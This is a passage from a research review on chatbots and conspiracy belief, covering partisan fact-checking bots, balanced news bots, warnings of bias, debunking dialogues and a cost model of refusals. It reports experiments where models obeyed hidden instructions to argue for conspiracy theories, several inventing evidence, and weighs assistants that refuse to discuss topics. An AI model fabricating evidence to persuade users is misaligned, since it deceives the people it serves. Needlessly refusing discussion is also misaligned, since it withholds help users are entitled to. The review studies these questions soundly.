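*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) offers some evidence about which chatbot a refused user would pick if he decided to look elsewhere. The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, cite at least three sources, and include a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

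In one of the two studies, 293 Americans chose which chatbot to use. The menu listed examples of each chatbot's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't call either one liberal or conservative.

| Participants | Chose the left chatbot | Chose the right chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

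Most liberals and most conservatives chose the chatbot that matched their politics, without first being refused an answer. This fits the prediction that partisan products would attract customers even if mainstream assistants answered everything. But more than a third of conservatives chose the chatbot with left-leaning sources over the one with Fox News and Breitbart. Moderates also strongly preferred the left-leaning chatbot, possibly because they thought its sources were more reliable.

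However, participants were not offered a neutral option. Someone who leaves ChatGPT in real life can choose Gemini, Claude or a search engine, and many of the participants who picked a partisan chatbot might have chosen one of those instead. Participants also could not choose to stay with the assistant they already had. The 64.2% figure is therefore probably higher than the share of conservatives who would move to a conservative chatbot after a refusal.

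The participants were also paid, and they chose a tool for checking headlines based on a description of its sources. A conspiracy believer who wants to talk through his theory may look for other things, such as a promise not to censor him.

### Fact-checks from the other side

He and colleagues also measured how the chatbots affected people's trust in news. In the other study, 412 Americans used both chatbots, in random order. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a 5-point scale, discussed four with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each again. The participants who chose their own chatbot discussed all eight headlines with it, and also rated them before and after. Half the headlines were false, and equal numbers favoured each party.

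| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots assigned | Change in trust, chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts on headlines worked even when they came from the other side's chatbot. Participants mostly noticed the chatbots' politics, but how distant a chatbot seemed from their own views made little difference. The exception was that trust in true headlines that were politically distant from the participant rose less when the chatbot seemed distant too. For false headlines, which matter more here, the chatbot's perceived politics made no significant difference.

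No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so part of the change could come from rating the same headline again or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see. These effects can't account for most of the change, because trust moved in the direction of the verdict whether the verdict was right or wrong.

If this holds for conspiracy theories, users who think a mainstream assistant leans left might still accept its corrections, so refusing would miss more chances to correct them than the assistant's reputation among conservatives would suggest. But the headlines were recent, and most participants had probably never argued about them. It is easier to change someone's mind about a news story than about a belief they have held for years and discuss with friends.

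The right-leaning chatbot was also fairly accurate. It labelled 85–91% of false headlines correctly, compared with 90–91% for the left-leaning one, so it seldom told conservatives who chose it that a false story was true. Truth Social's search tool, also limited to conservative sources, gave a similar result, but He and colleagues had also told both of their chatbots to consult fact-checkers. None of the Gab prompts for Arya that journalists have quoted include this instruction, and people in this experiment followed wrong verdicts as well as right ones. It was harder to persuade them to believe a false headline than to doubt a true one, which suggests that ordinary users have some resistance to chatbots affirming false claims.

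The verdict of "unverifiable" comes closest to a refusal, since it leaves the question open. It usually lowered trust in the headline. Trust in false headlines fell by 0.49 points in one study and 0.66 in the other, while trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 in one and rose by 0.19 in the other. So a reply can change what people believe without taking a position. This is another reason to doubt the simple model's assumption that refused users who stay don't change their minds, though here the change would sometimes weaken belief in the false claim. However, the "unverifiable" verdict came with sources and a discussion, which a flat refusal lacks.

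### A chatbot that gave conspiracy believers both sides

Unlike the experiments above, *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) selected participants by their level of belief in conspiracies. From a large American survey panel, the researchers recruited 84 people who scored high on a questionnaire about conspiracies in general and 93 who scored low, leaving out everyone in between. All of them tried Infobot, a simple chatbot that offered eight articles about climate change and summarised the ones they clicked on. Four articles took the mainstream view and four opposed it, including two that alleged a secret plot.

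The believers trusted Infobot more, averaging 5.5 on a 7-point scale against 4.4. The gap in intention to use such a chatbot was wider, at 5.9 against 4.1. Dubey and colleagues had expected the believers to trust Infobot less, because conspiracy belief goes with distrust and defensiveness.

About 55% of the articles believers opened with Infobot were mainstream, almost the same share as in the other group, so they did not use it only to find agreement. They spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles, but also on one of the four opposing articles, so part of the difference may be that they read faster.

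One reason to be careful with the result is that the two groups in the first study did not differ in whether they believed that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers. Dubey and colleagues therefore ran a second study with people who did or didn't believe climate conspiracy theories in particular. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the believers again trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it. The second study had only 58 participants, 23 of them believers.

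Age is another possible explanation. About half of the believers in the first study were between 26 and 40, compared with roughly a sixth of the other group, and younger people may like chatbots more. Dubey and colleagues also excluded anyone who read fewer than four articles or spent less than 20 seconds with Infobot. This makes sense for a study of user experience, but it removes the people who disliked the chatbot enough to give up, and a study of whether users leave would need to include them.

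Infobot presented both sides, in this report's terms. It neither refused nor argued, and the researchers introduced it as balanced. The study therefore suggests that believers don't need a chatbot to affirm their theory in order to trust it, and that a fair hearing may be enough. If so, a mainstream assistant could keep many of them as users by setting out their case alongside the evidence, though the study didn't compare Infobot with a chatbot that corrected or refused them.

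However, Dubey told PsyPost, which published Dolan's article, that presenting fringe views beside the scientific consensus risks a false equivalence, and that the feature that made Infobot appealing could end up legitimising misinformation. A believer who stays with such an assistant hears less correction than one who stays with an assistant that argues back. Nobody has collected the data needed to tell whether he is better off than he would be with an affirming chatbot.

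Jan-Philipp Stein, a media psychologist at Chemnitz University of Technology, says in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that conspiracy theorists are among the people least likely to trust AI. This can be true alongside Dubey and colleagues' finding. Their participants had agreed to test a chatbot, and believers might distrust AI as a product of big companies but still warm to a particular chatbot that treats their views as worth reading. If Stein is right about believers in general, many never ask a mainstream assistant about their theory, so it can neither refuse nor correct them.

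### What people do after ChatGPT disagrees

People can also show a preference for agreement when they use a single chatbot. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* reports three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT, each covering a different point in the conversation.

The first study examined prompts written by two samples of just over 500 people. There was little sign that people asked for information supporting their existing views, and no sign that they avoided opposing information. In the second, 970 people saw replies that agreed with them, disagreed with them or were balanced. They found the disagreeing replies least credible, and after reading one they were more inclined to seek information that supported their own side. In the third, 495 people used previews to choose which arguments to read, and picked more that agreed with them.

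So people began with fairly open questions and became more selective once they had met disagreement. After a correction, a believer may well want a second opinion that he likes better, but he can ask ChatGPT itself for the best arguments against its correction and will usually get some. A refusal closes off that option, at least until he rewords the question. This is a reason to think that refusals send more people elsewhere than corrections do, even if corrections annoy them as much. The studies didn't test this, since their design included no refusals and gave participants no other chatbot to turn to.

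Need for cognitive closure was inconsistently related to this selectiveness. Intellectual humility, the readiness to admit one might be wrong, was more consistently linked to openness to information from either side. Together with Nahar and colleagues' results, this suggests that a wish for definite answers makes people less tolerant of a chatbot that refuses, but does not reliably make them want agreement more. Users who dislike refusals for this reason might be content with any chatbot that gives them a firm answer, including one that corrects them.

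### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

Complaints that mainstream assistants are biased could also weaken the corrections these assistants give. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how a warning of bias affects a conversation. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, had three turns to change each participant's mind.

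Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and another quarter read that AI systems may be biased, without being told how. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of that group also read about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were likely to dislike. Everything in the messages about Altman was true, and the researchers could use his record to present him as sympathetic to either party.

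| Message before the conversation | Average change in agreement with the mistaken view (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | −1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | −0.93 |
| The same, with details about Altman | −0.86 |

The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up their view completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning that ChatGPT could be wrong had no detectable effect, so the reduction came from hearing that ChatGPT favoured the other side. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally.

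Even so, more than 70% of the effect remained. In the simple model of harm, this would lower b, the fall in belief among users who stay and are corrected, from 10 points to about 7. Correcting people would still be well worth doing, because if 10% of users left after a refusal and 5% after a correction, the harm from lost correction would be 6.8 points, far more than the 0.5 from displacement.

The warned participants stayed in the conversation and wrote and argued more, which is closer to what Hirschman called voice than to exit. But they were paid to finish, so leaving would have cost them money. Afterwards they were a fifth of a standard deviation less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. The question was about AI in general, so the answers can't show whether they would have preferred a chatbot from their own side or none at all.

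DiGiuseppe and Robison found a larger effect of perceived bias than He and colleagues did, possibly because the tasks differed. He and colleagues' participants asked a chatbot to check a headline, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against an opinion participants had already stated. Their explicit warning was also harder to overlook than He and colleagues' list of sources. Arguing against a stated opinion is more like arguing with a conspiracy believer, so the drop of about a quarter may be the better guide to how distrust affects corrections.

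Users might take a refusal as a sign of bias. Someone who sees Gemini decline to discuss the moon landing may conclude that Google has taken a side, and then give less weight to Gemini's corrections on other subjects. Nahar and colleagues found no such spillover, but the refusals they tested were about neutral subjects and either gave no reason or cited a lack of information. An experiment with refusals on politically sensitive subjects could find a different result.

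### The missing experiment

None of these studies had a chatbot refuse conspiracy believers and then recorded where they went. Researchers could combine the studies' methods fairly easily to test this. They could recruit believers with screening like Dubey and colleagues' and have each discuss their own theory with a chatbot randomly assigned to refuse, correct them or present both sides. They could then offer a menu like He and colleagues', with the same chatbot, another mainstream assistant, a partisan chatbot, an uncensored one, a search engine and the choice to stop. The main result would be the difference in exit rates between refusal and correction.

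If 10% of believers left after a refusal and 5% after a correction, the study would need about 430 believers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only a quarter of those who left chose a chatbot that affirmed their theory, detecting a difference in how many did so would take about 1,800 per group. The experiments described here had between 58 and about 2,100 people in total, and only the smallest samples consisted of believers.

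A menu also makes switching too easy, because it tells people that the alternatives exist. Some participants could get no menu and agree to share their chatbot use for the following month, which would show whether refused users look for other chatbots on their own. Finally, the researchers would be steering some people towards chatbots that may tell them falsehoods. He and colleagues told their participants afterwards which headlines were true. A study of this kind would need to do at least that, and probably give a full correction to anyone who had spent time with a chatbot such as Arya.

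## Experiments on what the conversation does to belief

Several experiments have measured how much talking to a chatbot changes people's beliefs. They provide estimates of two quantities in the simple model of harm: b, the average fall in belief among users who stay and hear a correction, and d, the average rise among users who move to another chatbot. For believers, b is mostly between 7 and 17 points on a 100-point scale. d is much less certain because the experiments with affirming chatbots recruited people who were unsure about a theory, not people who believed it.

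### Arguing believers out of a theory

The best-known experiments are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory, gave their evidence for it and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers gave this evidence to GPT-4 Turbo and told it to change the person's mind over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

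Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, treated participants' belief fell by about a fifth. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment ten days and two months later, their average belief had not changed significantly since the conversation. But only 27% of those treated in that experiment had dropped below the midpoint of the scale. Most still believed the theory, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out to Science News.

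The journal Science, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not consistently apply the screening criteria described in the article, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and his co-authors reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, and Science was evaluating those results when it issued the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

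Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran the original experiment, also repeated it in *Just the Facts* (2026). Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with GPT-5.2, compared with 1.4 points in a control group. In a separate experiment with 1,290 believers and an older model, GPT-4, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which features mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
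|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. These results suggest that an ordinary assistant could change someone's mind about the moon landing by giving the facts, even though it has no instructions to do so. The AI in the last version still said that the theory was false, so an assistant that politely says the moon landing happened but leaves out the evidence might lose about two-thirds of b.

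A single message tailored to the participant's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a conversation. A real user who reads only one reply would therefore still get most of the benefit of a correction.

### Where correction does less

Gemini's refusals in 2024 mostly concerned recent politics, where correction seems to be less effective. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited people with conspiratorial views about the shooting at Trump's rally in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment took place within two weeks of the event. Belief fell by about 7 points more among people who discussed their views with a language model than in the control groups, roughly half the usual effect for older theories. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot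 at Trump, the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution.

Even so, the conversations lowered belief by about 6 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did. An assistant that refuses to discuss breaking news and suggests a search engine may therefore forgo most of the reduction in belief that a conversation could produce, even if the user follows the suggestion.

Chatbots were also less effective against COVID-19 theories. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that belief fell 7.9 points relative to a control group when participants knew they were talking to an AI. It fell 13.8 points when participants thought the same chatbot was a person, apparently because they considered it more neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had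 found no such difference for conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health feels more personal, and that people may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study.

The table shows b for different groups, measured against people who talked about something else.

| Source | Participants | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Believers in any theory | 12.3 and 16.8 |
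| *Just the Facts* | Believers in any theory | 13.1 |
| Ballot and colleagues | Believers in COVID-19 theories | 7.9 |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Believers in theories about the two shootings | 7.0 and 7.5 |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Those who called their theory extremely important to them | 5.8 |

The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. It is probably a better estimate than the averages for the people whom advocates of the displacement claim worry about. But in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that short conversations weakened even beliefs tied to prejudice.

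Two studies had less success. In one, *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot asked believers about their reasons and doubts without offering any facts. Their belief fell, but no more than it did among people who reflected on their reasons or doubts without a chatbot. Belief did not fall among the most conspiracy-minded participants. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, it fell by 9 points among people in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief when GPT-4 Turbo gave them evidence. This suggests that the street epistemologist failed with such people because it offered no facts, though the 2024 experiments measured conspiracy-mindedness differently.

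The other is a master's thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), in which 15 people discussed election fraud with ChatGPT and ten discussed music. The median change in belief was zero in both groups. Fifteen people are too few to rule out an average fall of 10 points, and a median of zero is possible even if a few of them changed their beliefs a lot. In the 2024 experiments, belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 election fell by 10.6 points. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud, and conversations with an AI reduced these beliefs too.

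### Arguing unsure people into a theory

The main evidence on affirming chatbots comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued against the theory (debunking) or for it (bunking). In every experiment but the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

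| Model | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it, unless its instructions required accuracy. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supported the theory with made-up evidence.

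GPT-4o with its safeguards in place tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without them, and was about as persuasive. So a chatbot's instructions may matter more than whether anyone has removed its refusals.

The averages don't show how differently the two groups responded. In the first experiment, the beliefs of 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the bunking group. Bunking more often persuaded people that a theory might have something to it, while debunking persuaded fewer people but changed their minds more.

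Participants also liked the bunking chatbot better. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking. People rated the bunking chatbot's arguments as stronger, its information as newer and its manner as more collaborative, and they did not see it as more biased. A user who reaches an affirming chatbot may see little reason to leave. But the difference in trust was small, and the paper is inconsistent about these ratings. In one analysis that pools all four experiments, participants rated the debunking chatbot higher.

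Bunking had much less effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking lowered the share who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. Bunking raised it by at most 9 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any model. An assistant that refuses to engage may therefore also miss a chance to make believers less likely to spread their theory.

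### Correcting people afterwards

For ethical reasons, the researchers told everyone in the bunking groups that the AI may have misled them, then had a second chatbot rebut the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below where it started. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails ended at 10%.

In principle, then, a mainstream assistant could undo the harm if a user comes back from an affirming chatbot and asks about the theory again. An assistant that refuses can't do this. But the experiment made correction unusually easy. Participants had just read a warning that they had probably seen false claims, and the second chatbot had the full transcript, including the first chatbot's instructions. Arya's users get no such warning, and ChatGPT can't see what Arya told them.

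### Accuracy instructions and GPT-5.2

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the effect of bunking by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of bunking conversations in which GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory. It often ended up arguing against the theory after it began listing facts, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did try to promote the theory, it was still somewhat persuasive because it could choose true but misleading details. A partisan chatbot could do the same without stating a falsehood.

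When GPT-5.2 was told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to lie, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, declined in 15.6% and complied in 21.4%. Belief fell by 14 points on average among people assigned to these conversations. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88–97% of conversations. These figures measure how the models respond to hidden instructions from whoever sets up the chatbot, so they don't show how the same models answer an ordinary user who asks about the moon.

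Costello, Pelrine and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as almost entirely refusing to promote conspiracies. It refused to argue for a falsehood and, in most cases, went on to correct it. The displacement claim concerns a different kind of refusal, such as Gemini's stock replies in 2024, which refused to discuss the subject. Developers can therefore stop a model from promoting conspiracy theories without making it avoid them, and evidence that refusals drive users away would not be an argument against this safeguard. The safeguard might even reduce displacement to partisan chatbots, because a company that built one on such a model would struggle to make it affirm its customers' theories.

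### Chatbots with a hidden political slant

A partisan chatbot may also influence people who don't share its politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage, with a version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants then acted as a mayor dividing money among four public services, with the same chatbot as an adviser.

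People in both parties moved towards the chatbot's side. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. But in the discussion task, the conservative chatbot did not make Republicans significantly more favorable to conservative proposals, perhaps because they already supported them. The liberal chatbot raised support for liberal proposals no more than the neutral one, which also increased it.

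Fisher and colleagues found that participants who noticed the slant changed their views about as much as those who didn't. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when they warned people in advance that it favored the other party. Noticing a slant during a conversation may reduce persuasion less than expecting one. Fisher and colleagues did not assign people to notice the slant, though, so their evidence on this point is weaker.

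For d, the study suggests that users could absorb a partisan chatbot's views without seeking them out. Someone who moves to Arya because Gemini wouldn't discuss the moon landing might also pick up its views on immigration. But most participants knew little about the subjects they discussed, and opinions on covenant marriage are probably easier to change than a belief that NASA faked Apollo 11. Arya's users also know its politics before they start. The closest test of openly partisan sources is He and colleagues' experiment, in which people followed wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

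### How well these values fit users who leave

The bunking experiments probably overstate d for committed believers. In *Just the Facts*, believers started at an average of about 81 points out of 100, so an affirming chatbot could have raised their belief by about 19 points at most, compared with 50 for someone who starts at 50. The bunking results are a better guide to the curious user, whom Arya also pushed hardest in Dukić and colleagues' test.

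Other features of these experiments could make d too low. Participants did not choose their chatbot. Someone who picks Arya for its politics may trust it more, and in the bunking experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions. Repeated agreement could also harden a belief without any new argument. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and the default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. Finally, the researchers corrected everyone in the bunking groups straight away, so nobody knows whether the rise in belief would have lasted two months, as the fall did.

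The measured values of b are probably too high for real users. The participants were paid volunteers, so believers who would never agree to talk to an AI are missing. Distrust of AI seems to lower b only modestly. Across three experiments, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points. Strong attachment to the theory may lower b more. A believer who is both distrustful of AI and strongly attached to the theory might move by 5 points or fewer.

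Payment also kept people in the conversation. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 5.1% of those assigned to a debunking conversation dropped out after it began, compared with 2.4% of those who discussed something unrelated. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and quitting a survey is different from moving to another chatbot. Still, this is one of the few indications of how many people leave when a chatbot corrects them, and the share would presumably be higher without payment.

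None of the participants had just left an assistant in anger. Anger at a refusal would mainly affect d, because the user might see the next chatbot as an ally and believe it more readily. It wouldn't directly change b, which describes people who got a correction instead of a refusal, but it could make later corrections from the same assistant less effective. People who get angry enough to leave are also likely to be the most attached to their theory. Their belief would have fallen less if the assistant had engaged them, and they have less room to become more convinced.

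These values can go into the model's formula for how much worse refusing is than engaging, assuming that 40% of users leave after a refusal and 5% after a correction. For a committed believer, b is 5. If a quarter of those who leave reach an affirming chatbot and become 20 points more convinced, d is also 5. Compared with engaging, refusing then leaves belief higher by an average of 1.75 points through displacement and 4.75 points through lost correction. If everyone who left reached an affirming chatbot, d would be 20 and displacement would be the larger harm, at 7 points. For an unsure user, with b at 12 and a rise of 23 points after affirmation, displacement accounts for about 2 points and lost correction for 11.4 if a quarter of those who leave reach an affirming chatbot.

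In an average, ten people who each become 1 point less convinced offset one person who becomes 10 points more convinced. If the danger comes mainly from a few people who grow certain enough to act, average belief understates the harm of displacement. The debunking experiments provide little evidence about this danger. Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked about support for political violence after Kirk's death, but it was already so low in every group that the conversations could hardly reduce it.
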